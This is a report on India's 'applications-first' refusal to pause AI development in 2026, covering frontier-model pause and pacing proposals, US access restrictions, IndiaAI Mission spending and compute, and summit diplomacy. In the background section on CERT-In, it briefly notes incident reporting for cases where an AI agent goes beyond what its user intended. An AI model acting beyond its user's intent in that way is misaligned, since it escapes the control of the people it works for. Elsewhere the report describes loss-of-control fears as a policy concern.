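# India's applications-first answer to calls to slow frontier AI (September 2026)

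## Background: frontier models, pause calls and India's IT ministry

On 21 September 2026, unnamed sources in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said that India had no reason to pause its work on artificial intelligence (AI), because it does not build the most advanced models and focuses on applications for its own people. Journalists had asked about a pause because staff and executives of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were publicly warning that humans could lose control of the companies' most powerful systems. No Indian company trains such systems, but the government had spent the summer seeking access to American ones and was funding smaller models at home, so a slowdown was likely to affect India too.

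The Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, reported the remarks, and Business Standard published them the same evening in *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). "Applications-first" is shorthand for the policy behind them, which puts useful applications and smaller models ahead of competing at the frontier. To judge that policy, readers need a few technical terms and some idea of who was speaking and with what authority.

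### Models, applications and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in many fields and search code for security holes. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Because the frontier moves as more capable models are released, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is in 2026, and a country can fall further behind even as its own models improve.

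An application is a product or service built on a model for a particular use, such as crop advice or speech translation. Another use is finding software vulnerabilities, which CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, was doing in July 2026 by running existing AI models in a "war room". The news agency IANS reported in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) that the government wanted Mythos for this work and was meanwhile using substitutes with roughly 60 to 70 per cent of its capabilities. Building an application requires no new model, but the result depends heavily on which models the builder can get.

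A domestic model is one that an Indian organisation has trained. The government also calls such models "indigenous" or "sovereign". Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, has one with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) and another with 30 billion. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) lists both among the projects that the national AI programme supports. Developers still have to build applications, such as a crop-advice service, on top of these models, and they could equally use a foreign model.

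Training a model and running it have different costs. In training, the developer starts with random parameters, has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. For a frontier model, the developer repeats this over trillions of words, using many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions. Running the model, which engineers call inference, leaves the parameters fixed. The chips compute each piece of every answer, so the cost grows with the number of users. Developers must pay for training before the model has any customers, which is a large part of why so few companies train frontier models.

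Compute is the processing power that both activities use. India allocates it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic. By July 2026, the government had allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours under its national programme, according to Business Standard. About 1,060 chips running nonstop would deliver that amount in a year, and 10,000 chips would deliver it in 39 days. GPU-hours are a crude measure because a new chip does much more work in an hour than an old one.

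If every frontier developer stopped training models tomorrow, the existing ones would still run. An Indian company with a translation service built on one of them could carry on as before, but it would not get the better model it was expecting next year.

### Pause, pacing, release rules and limits on use

News reports in September 2026 used "pause", "halt" and "slowdown" more or less interchangeably, often to describe proposals that involved none of these. At least four kinds of measure were under discussion, and they would affect India very differently.

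A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing more capable models. It restricts only developers who would otherwise train or release them, so it would require almost nothing of a country without a frontier developer. But a broadly worded pause, such as one on all AI research or on every training run above a fairly low compute threshold, could cover a 105-billion-parameter model in Bengaluru as well as the next Claude.

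Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, popularized the term. The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and they fear that capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that the option exists if it is needed. The statement does not call for an immediate halt or mention India.

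If such tools came into use, they would bind frontier developers and the governments with authority over them, but they might also affect India indirectly. An international scheme would probably have to track large clusters of chips wherever they are, so a country that hosts big data centres for foreign firms could be required to report or inspect even if it trained no models itself. This is a guess, since nobody has yet designed such a scheme, but it is a reason not to treat pacing as a purely American matter.

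Regulation of release governs who may use a finished model, and when, but does not restrict training. The United States provided two examples in the summer of 2026. On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive that, by the company's account, required it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to users whom the Trump administration had approved after a cybersecurity review.

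Neither measure legally binds India, since each applies to an American company, but Indian users still lose the model. The Indian government had worried about such losses well before anyone asked about a pause. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, raised the issue with American officials in Washington in June. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said afterwards, as quoted by the news agency ANI in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He added that the Americans had indicated that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government nonetheless began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, to soften the effect of any future restriction.

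A state without its own AI laboratory can also set conditions that a foreign model must meet before its citizens can buy it. In July, Krishnan noted in Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models. He took this as a sign of how much thinking had changed.

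Limits on use apply to what people do with a model, whoever trained it, and India already has some. In February 2026 the government amended its IT rules to require platforms such as X and Instagram to take down AI-generated content, including deepfakes, within three hours of a competent authority or a court flagging it (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). The platform's duty is the same whether the content came from a frontier model or a small free one. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might add another limit by asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to give priority to domestic models and avoid foreign frontier systems.

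Rules of this kind fully bind people and companies in India, and India can write them without waiting for anyone. They also apply to the country's most immediate problems. Analysts who spoke to the Singapore broadcaster CNA for *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider adoption, and managing its consequences, a more immediate concern for India than the risks of frontier AI. An official can accurately say that a pause would require little of India, but most questions about AI regulation would still need answers.

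### The ministry, the Mission and CERT-In

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which most newspapers call the IT ministry, writes India's rules for online platforms and is in charge of national AI policy. Its minister is Ashwini Vaishnaw, who was still in office in early December 2026, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) described him as a Union (central government) minister. Four days before the September briefing, Vaishnaw said on the record that AI needs regulation, chiefly for user safety, and that AI safety is harder to imagine than the safety of a physical technology such as nuclear power.

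Krishnan, as secretary, runs the ministry's administration under the minister. He too kept his post, and IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) quotes him as secretary on 4 December.

The ministry spends most of its AI money through the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme the government approved in March 2024. The mission's budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time, covers compute, models, datasets, skills, applications and safety work.

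Organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In, which belongs to the same ministry. At an industry summit in July, Krishnan urged companies to do so promptly, according to Prokerala's *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity* (2026). The September sources said the reporting requirement already covers cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, goes beyond what its user intended.

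### What a briefing by "ministry sources" is worth

Officials quoted as "sources" speak to reporters on condition that they are not named. Reporters get a quicker and often franker answer than a press release would give, and the ministry gets its view into the newspapers without attaching anyone's name to it. Readers cannot tell how senior the official was or whether the minister had approved the statement beforehand.

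A briefing shows how people inside the ministry were thinking on a given day, and the quotation marks in PTI's report suggest that the words are close to what they said, but it creates no obligation. Platforms have to obey the February amendments to the IT rules because the government formally notified them. A statement to Parliament falls between the two. webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the Lok Sabha (the lower house) in July that the government was aware of cyber threats that draw on AI. That put the government's position on the record, where members can quote it back at him. They can't do that to a source, so the ministry could change its mind about a pause without having to withdraw anything.

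In July the fact-checking unit of the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, dismissed as fake a media report that MeitY had directed other ministries not to deploy OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models. It advised people to rely only on official websites and verified sources, according to webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). Taken literally, that advice would also rule out the September briefing. But the bureau was denying that a specific order existed, which is easy to check. Reports of what officials are only considering, such as the November report about defence and aerospace, which concerned a possible request, are much harder to confirm or refute.

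Attributions also become firmer as a story is repeated. PTI's text of 21 September credits "IT Ministry sources", while the headline above it credits the IT ministry. A week later, Business Standard wrote that MeitY "has said" there is no reason to pause, although there had been no new statement.

Named officials have publicly supported one part of the answer, the preference for applications. Krishnan said in July that India should aim to become the world's hub for AI applications and solutions, as The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India's goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026) reports. Vaishnaw used nearly the same language in November, according to webindia123's *India focused on becoming AI application capital of the world* (2026). This preference is thus the ministry's settled public position, and the briefing adds little to it. However, PTI's quotations on the refusal to pause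 come from the unnamed sources.

The IT ministry does not speak for every part of the government with an interest in AI. At the same July summit where Krishnan talked about incident reporting, Amit Sharma, an adviser in the Ministry of Defence, called for a national roadmap for developing frontier models, according to Prokerala. Sharma said that India's defence research organisation had already asked for information on how to create foundational models, which are general-purpose models that others build on.

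## How India came to put applications first, 2023 to February 2026

### A pause letter and a reply to Parliament

A call to pause AI had reached India once before, in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The letter had 27,565 signatories by early May, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

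The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers. If the companies did not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write common safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories said expressly that they were not calling for a halt to AI development in general, and no Indian company was training anything close to GPT-4, so the pause would not have required anything of Indian companies. But the signatories also wanted developers and policymakers to set up new AI regulators and track large pools of computing power, and those requests could apply to any country.

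Some prominent Indians shared the worry. On 3 April 2023, PTI reported on an open letter from Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of the government think tank NITI Aayog; Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho; and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT (Telematics Wire, 2023). They accepted that a developing country needs AI, but feared for millions of jobs and thought the consequences for humanity "potentially catastrophic". They wanted a debate on how India should use the technology for its national goals.

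Two days later Ashwini Vaishnaw, already IT minister, answered a written question from Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of Parliament, about whether the government planned to regulate AI. He replied that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* and Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* give the same wording. Vaishnaw was ruling out both a law and any control over how fast AI grows, and the second is the closer precedent for the ministry's answer in 2026. But he was not replying to the open letter, and Yadav had not asked about a pause. Vaishnaw acknowledged risks from bias, invasions of privacy and a lack of transparency, but Inc42 did not report him naming loss of control, the fear behind the American letter. He also said that government bodies were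 working on standards for responsible AI.

The government did not hold to this for long. By June, according to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), the IT ministry was indicating that it would regulate AI after all, through a proposed Digital India Act. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, found that the ministry had published a blueprint for that Act, including the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", at around the time Vaishnaw told Parliament that the ministry planned no AI law. In November 2024 the Act was still a proposal, and officials were considering amending the existing Information Technology Act of 2000 as a quicker route.

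### Bletchley Park, November 2023

India joined 27 other countries and the European Union at the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. They agreed a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They said the harm might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. India thus endorsed a much graver description of AI risk than Vaishnaw had given Parliament in April.

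The signatories made modest commitments to identify shared risks, build up the science and write risk-based policies, which could differ with "national circumstances", but they did not agree to a pause. They said developers of frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety and should test and evaluate their systems. The declaration also recommends "pro-innovation and proportionate" rules and support for developing countries that want to build up their AI capacity. An Indian official can accurately cite those passages, which India signed, in favour of an applications-first policy. It would be harder to use the declaration to argue that frontier risk is only other countries' concern, since the signatories called such risks "inherently international".

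Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, spoke for India. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) reports him as saying that governments had learned over the previous 10 to 15 years that allowing "innovation to get ahead of regulation" led to toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" on social media, and that India did not want the same for AI. He was drawing on experience with online platforms, and his remedy was accountability to users. Even so, two years later his ministry adopted the order of priorities he had warned against.

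### Two advisories in a fortnight

In March 2024 the government briefly tried to put regulation first, prompted by an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot. With national elections approaching, a journalist had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the episode to a directive that the IT ministry sent to online platforms on 1 March.

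In that directive, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), MeitY told platforms to obtain the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such a model's output as possibly wrong, and to make sure their systems did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry asked for immediate compliance and a report within 15 days, and it reminded platforms that breaking the IT Act or its rules could lead to prosecution.

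The advisory did not define "unreliable", set criteria for granting permission or give a time limit for decisions. Every large language model sometimes gives unreliable answers, so read literally, the clause covered all of them. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories do not create binding rules under Indian law. The ministry had in effect announced a licensing system without the legal power to run one. Chandrasekhar defended the aim, and ThePrint quoted him as saying that nobody could "escape accountability by apologising later".

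On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required the government's permission or a compliance report (Lexplosion, *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*). The labelling requirement stayed, and platforms still had to comply immediately (Inc42, *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*). A company could now release any model as long as it warned users about possible mistakes.

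Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the withdrawal as evidence of a government that adapts quickly. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, describe a less deliberate process. One official told them that another agency had been behind the March advisory and that the IT ministry itself preferred a light touch. A second official, who helps to frame AI policy, complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks, and a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report in favour of "proactive regulatory intervention". Their account fits the events better, because a government with one settled view would probably not have demanded permission and then dropped the demand two weeks later under criticism. But the claim about another agency deserves some caution, because it comes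 from one anonymous official and clears the ministry of blame.

Once the permission requirement was gone, the ministry settled on regulating the applications of AI and not the technology, a principle that a senior official had stated publicly. Applications thus came first in regulation as well as in spending. Mohanty and Sahu quote a start-up founder who saw a problem with this. If India's competitive advantage lies in applications, rules for companies that deploy AI fall on the part of the industry where India is strongest. A foreign company that only supplies the underlying model would escape most of them.

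### The IndiaAI Mission's budget

Between the two advisories, on 7 March 2024, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million) over five years. The government divided nearly all of it among the mission's seven parts.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: subsidised access to AI chips | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre: domestic models | 1,971 | 19% |
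| Finance for start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Application development | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

In March 2024 the government allotted one rupee in fifteen to applications, probably less than a reader who knew only the slogans of 2026 would expect. Compute and domestic models together took almost two-thirds. These shares slightly understate the support for applications, since companies that build them also need chips and can draw on the start-up fund. But the government plainly intended at the time for India to build its own models.

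The safety allocation was worth about $2.5 million at the time, to be spent over five years. That could pay for a number of university projects on bias or deepfake detection, but not for a laboratory able to test frontier models independently, which needs specialist staff and a good deal of its own compute. The government planned these allocations in March 2024 and could move money between parts later.

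### What DeepSeek changed

Until early 2025, the main arguments against training large models in India were cost and access to chips. American companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train such models, and US export controls made the best chips hard to get. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's leading public reasoning model on many tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free.

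DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. It used chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. At that price, the run would have used about 1 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's compute budget.

The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so building DeepSeek's model from scratch would have cost more. An Indian team would also have had to learn much of what DeepSeek's engineers already knew. Still, it had become difficult to argue that only a handful of American companies could afford to build a strong model, or that export controls would stop others from building one.

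Ten days after R1 came out, Vaishnaw announced that the government would support Indian foundation models, and the Mission invited proposals from companies and researchers. In April it selected Sarvam AI as the first developer. The Mission usually supported developers by subsidising time on its chips.

Another lesson from R1 favoured applications. If a Chinese company gives away a model close to the frontier, an Indian developer can adapt it for crop advice or court translation and avoid most of the cost of training. The government acted on both lessons. In December 2025, PIB described a state-backed project called BharatGen that planned models of up to trillions of parameters, alongside work by Sarvam on voice services and document processing for citizens. Another PIB background paper lists start-ups working on Indian-language models, medical diagnosis and engineering simulation. Most of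 these projects are aimed at a particular use or set of languages, which is consistent with an applications-first policy. A trillion-parameter model is a different kind of undertaking, as large as some of the biggest anyone has trained.

### "Innovation over restraint"

In late 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement among officials, companies and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the time being. The IT ministry made this its policy on 5 November 2025, when it published the India AI Governance Guidelines. The drafting committee concluded that existing laws, such as those on information technology, data protection and consumer rights, could handle many of the risks. The ministry changed its mind about a separate AI law during 2026.

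The Guidelines rest on seven principles, which the ministry calls sutras. People usually quote the third by its title, "Innovation over Restraint", but the full principle is that responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint, all other things being equal. That last condition makes the principle a tie-breaker, so an official with good evidence that a product is dangerous can restrict it without contradicting the Guidelines. The word "responsible" brings in the other principles, including accountability and safety, so a developer who ignores those has no claim to priority.

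In practice, the principle means that a regulator without good evidence lets a product go ahead unless an objector can show why it should not. This seems reasonable for most applications. If a crop-advice service gives bad recommendations, farmers and officials will notice within a season or two, and the ministry can step in before the damage spreads far. But warnings about losing control of a frontier system concern models that do not exist yet. Evidence will therefore be thin for as long as prevention is still possible, and regulators applying the principle will nearly always decide in favour of innovation. The committee listed loss of control as a risk but gave regulators no special rule for risks of this type, where waiting for proof could be a mistake.

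The institutions that came with the Guidelines are mainly advisory. The finance ministry's annual Economic Survey describes them in a chapter titled *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*. They include an AI Governance Group, a technical committee to assist it and an AI Safety Institute. The institute is to analyse emerging risks, look for gaps in regulation, coordinate safety work and run training programmes, but none of these tasks would let it stop the release of a model.

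### The Economic Survey's case against chasing the frontier

The finance ministry's economists made the most detailed argument for applications in the Economic Survey for 2025-26, published on 29 January 2026. India's technology industry was divided over the question at the time, according to Storyboard18's *India should prioritise AI applications, not large-scale frontier models, says Economic Survey* (2026). The Survey's advice to the government does not bind any ministry, but it includes the reasoning that speeches and briefings tend to leave out.

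The economists first argue that a few large firms have the capital, chips and engineers to build frontier models, and that their demand raises the price of all three for everyone else. Export restrictions on advanced processors make catching up harder still. The attempt would therefore carry "prohibitive fiscal costs", and the economists think the approach may not last because the leading companies are borrowing heavily and their revenues are uncertain. Money spent on catching up would also be unavailable for systems that serve Indian health care or farming.

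Data centres also use electricity and water that households and factories need, and the Survey calls power, finance "and especially water" binding constraints for India. A single AI data centre can consume up to two million litres of water a day. Large centres can destabilise a power grid. In Northern Virginia in July 2024, data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at the same moment, and grid operators had to act fast to prevent a blackout.

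To test whether cheaper credit could relieve India's shortage of computing capacity, the economists built a simulation in which data-centre operators compete for finance, chips and grid connections over ten years. In the baseline, demand for capacity grows by 24 per cent a year, operators borrow at 9 per cent and new power supply takes three years to arrive. Operators are short of finance at first, but this eases as their revenues rise, and they spend most of the ten years waiting for GPUs. In a second run, foreign demand for chips grows roughly twice as fast, which raises prices and keeps operators short of finance for longer. In a third, domestic demand grows by 32 per cent a year and investors accept a 10 per cent return instead of 15. Operators then wait two quarters less for finance but start waiting for GPUs sooner.

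The economists rightly present this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the result depends heavily on their assumptions. They assumed that access to chips is partly a matter of chance and always involves a minimum delay, so a queue for chips was bound to appear somewhere. The simulation also covers data centres of every kind, so it cannot show whether India could assemble enough chips for the single large training run that a frontier model requires. It does support the narrower point that subsidies for Indian operators will not get them chips that foreign suppliers have sold to someone else.

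Given these limits, the Survey favours small models, each trained or adapted for a defined task. They need less computing power, and some can run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so start-ups, universities and public agencies can afford to build them. A hospital or a defence unit can keep its data on its own machines. The Survey adds that India, as a late starter, can see which investments go wrong elsewhere before making its own.

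The Survey's examples are uneven. One AI-based network has helped 1.8 million farmers in 12 states with prices and logistics, and two cancer-screening tools work in places with few specialists. But a scheme to monitor learning in Pimpri-Chinchwad, a city near Pune, covers 18 classrooms in three schools, too few to show much about education in India. The constraints the Survey describes are real, and its claim that small models are a better use of money than a frontier model is plausible. But it doesn't estimate what a frontier model would cost India or what a rupee spent on small models would return, which is a bigger gap than the uneven examples.

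Small models also leave India dependent on large ones. Developers commonly make a small model by adapting someone else's open model or by training it on a larger model's output. The Survey recommends open models and cites evidence from 2024 that the best of them were catching up with frontier models. That approach depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their work. For some tasks, a sector model is also a poor substitute for a large one, as CERT-In found within months when it had to manage without Mythos.

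The economists recognise the danger of dependence, calling passive consumption "the riskiest position of all". They grant that India's existing efforts to build large models will produce useful know-how, but they object to making such models the centrepiece of policy.

The Survey is more cautious about the speed of adoption than the slogan "innovation over restraint" suggests. India has many workers and a thin safety net, so companies that automate quickly could destroy jobs faster than the economy creates them. The Survey proposes an AI Economic Council that would sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer". Eight months before the September briefing, then, the government's own economists wanted to hold back some applications, though their proposal had nothing to do with slowing frontier research.

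Their section on safety, which they introduce as the most important, goes beyond the Guidelines. They want companies to be required to publish the results of their safety evaluations. They also want the AI Safety Institute to test models against worst-case scenarios with its British or American counterparts, and to set firm limits on uses such as predictive policing and facial recognition. The economists worry that a person with no scientific training could use AI to engineer a pathogen, a risk that does not depend on where the model comes from. They are less clear on timing. Their roadmap puts coordination first, capacity next and "binding policy leverage last", yet they conclude that safety has to develop alongside deployment and "not in its aftermath". A government could follow the roadmap for years without developing safety alongside deployment.

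### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. It had three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. About 600,000 people attended and more than 100 countries sent delegations, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Earlier hosts had asked how to develop and govern frontier models safely, but India wanted to discuss how to get existing AI to people whom technology had served badly, through agriculture, health care, education and public administration.

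Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley summit declaration, 14 in Seoul's in 2024, 6 in Paris's in 2025 and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi declaration refers instead to "secure and trusted AI". It recommends voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation, and it presents public trust as the condition for AI's social and economic benefits.

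The trend began before the Delhi summit. The count had already fallen by more than half at Paris, and in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, while the United States turned its own into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But India won much wider agreement, with 92 countries endorsing the Delhi declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign at Paris, but the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. The declaration was voluntary, and a text that those three countries could all accept was unlikely to constrain any of them much.

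The companies' promises changed too. At Bletchley, governments and companies had agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, and at Seoul 16 companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety. In New Delhi, 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam AI, undertook to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. Both promises are worthwhile. People who speak only Santali or Bhojpuri get little use from a model that works badly in their language, and earlier summits had paid them little attention. But neither promise addresses the risk that a model could be dangerous regardless of the language it is used in.

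Britain had already objected that the Paris statement neither clarified global governance nor went far enough on AI and national security. The New Delhi statement fell further short by that standard, but Britain signed it. Anyone who had hoped the summits would prepare governments for a frontier AI emergency lost a regular meeting of heads of government with that subject at the top of the agenda. Safety remained lower on the agenda, in a working group that proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and methods for developing countries. Singh and colleagues regard the new emphasis as a gain on the whole, because it made the spread of AI to poorer countries a legitimate aim of diplomacy rather than something to discuss once safety was settled. They are less sure about one of the summit's main products, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI across borders, which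 they say could end up well-intentioned but little used.

The summit also brought large sums for infrastructure, despite the emphasis on applications. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment, and the government set a target of 100,000 GPUs in its national compute pool by the end of 2026. Three weeks before the summit, the government's own economists had warned against building up compute indiscriminately in a country short of water and power.

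## What the IndiaAI Mission had built by September 2026

The ministry's sources said in September that India is not at the frontier and that it concentrates on applications. The IndiaAI Mission's records strongly support the first claim. They support the second less well, because most of the money the Mission has committed to computing has gone to teams training new models.

### How the compute scheme works

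Most of the chips the government offers belong to data-centre companies, which buy them and run them in their own data centres. The government asks companies to bid an hourly rent for each type of chip, and the lowest bid, called the L1 price, becomes the reference rate. Companies that join the scheme are officially called "empanelled" providers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) names Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services among them, along with smaller firms such as E2E Networks.

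To get computing time on chips, a start-up, university or public agency registers on the portal of IndiaAI, the ministry unit that runs the Mission. It drafts a bill from the rate list and requests the time and a subsidy together. If officials approve, the government pays part of the bill, typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to the cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate, cited in *India's AI compute race* (Akshita Singh, 2026).

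By March 2026 the providers had committed 38,231 GPUs, according to a parliamentary reply reported in *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Business Standard reports that ten companies offered 18,693 chips in the first bidding round, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s. The H100 is a 2022 design that developers still use to train large models, and the H200 is a version with more memory. The pool also contains cheaper chips, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, which costs ₹57 an hour.

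Ministers usually quote an average price of ₹65 an hour, but a team training a large model pays more. After three rounds of bidding, the average L1 price was about ₹115, and the H100 cost about ₹140. The subsidy probably explains most of the difference between ₹65 and ₹115. An AMD MI325X, a newer chip for large models, cost ₹169 in February 2026, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner*. Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2025 that an H100 cost ₹92 an hour, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. That is almost exactly 40 per cent less than the on-demand H100 price of ₹153 that veda.ng found in the official bid tables.

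The rates are low even before the subsidy. E2E Networks bid ₹139 an hour for an H100 on a six-month lease, according to a table from PIB. The company charges $3.99 an hour on demand, or roughly ₹370, according to its price list, *Simple GPU pricing that scales with your AI ambitions*. PIB's table also lists savings of almost 90 per cent for servers with eight H100s, but these are hard to believe because they depend on a "market price" more than three times what eight single H100s cost in the same table.

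### Money spent and chips in use

The Mission has spent far less than budgeted. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, puts actual spending in the financial year 2024-25 at ₹19 crore. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and then budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore in all, less than 4 per cent of the ₹10,372 crore planned for five years, according to the parliamentary reply that veda.ng analyses.

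The mission has committed far more compute subsidy than it has paid out. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives the portal's running total of compute subsidy as ₹1,326 crore, more than three times the money IndiaAI had received by February. Takshashila describes ₹1,100 crore of subsidy as "disbursed", but the ministry can't have paid out more than it had, so most of that sum must be commitments.

Many of the chips are idle. The Economic Times, cited by veda.ng, reported on a letter from IndiaAI to the providers, who had by then committed 33,099 chips. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22 per cent of the total. The ministry has not published these numbers. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October study by the American research firm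 Rhodium Group, calls India's computing capacity "severely underutilized".

The ministry's remedy is to let providers rent chips to foreign customers at commercial rates. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of chip time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive. A government preparing to train a frontier model would instead be short of chips, since a single training run could occupy the whole pool for years.

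### What 9.3 million GPU-hours could train

The figures newspapers quoted in September come from Vaishnaw's written answer to the Lok Sabha on 22 July 2026. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government had supported 237 projects, allotted 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours and signed up 15 providers. Prasada repeated all three numbers in a reply two weeks later.

To compare this with a training run, the hours must be converted into arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so well-run training reaches about 40 per cent of that maximum, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 9.3 million hours, or about 33.5 billion seconds, gives about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

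This is slightly above 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. However, the threshold applies to training one model, and India divided its hours among 237 projects. The average project received about 39,000 hours, enough for 6 × 10^22 operations, or less than 1 per cent of the threshold.

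Most of the assumptions in this calculation overstate how much computing India has for training. Many of the chips are slower than an H100, small teams rarely reach 40 per cent of peak speed, and much of the chip time goes to running or adapting models. One assumption understates it, because a team that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many operations from the same chip.

The 9.3 million figure is harder to defend. Sarvam AI alone received 4,096 H100s, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a total cost of ₹246.71 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The lease ran for six months, according to veda.ng, which would give Sarvam about 18 million GPU-hours, or twice the national total. The bill then works out at ₹137 per GPU-hour, very close to the official H100 rate, so the terms are probably as reported. The figure also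 looks low given the number of chips in use, because 7,418 chips would get through 9.3 million hours in 52 days.

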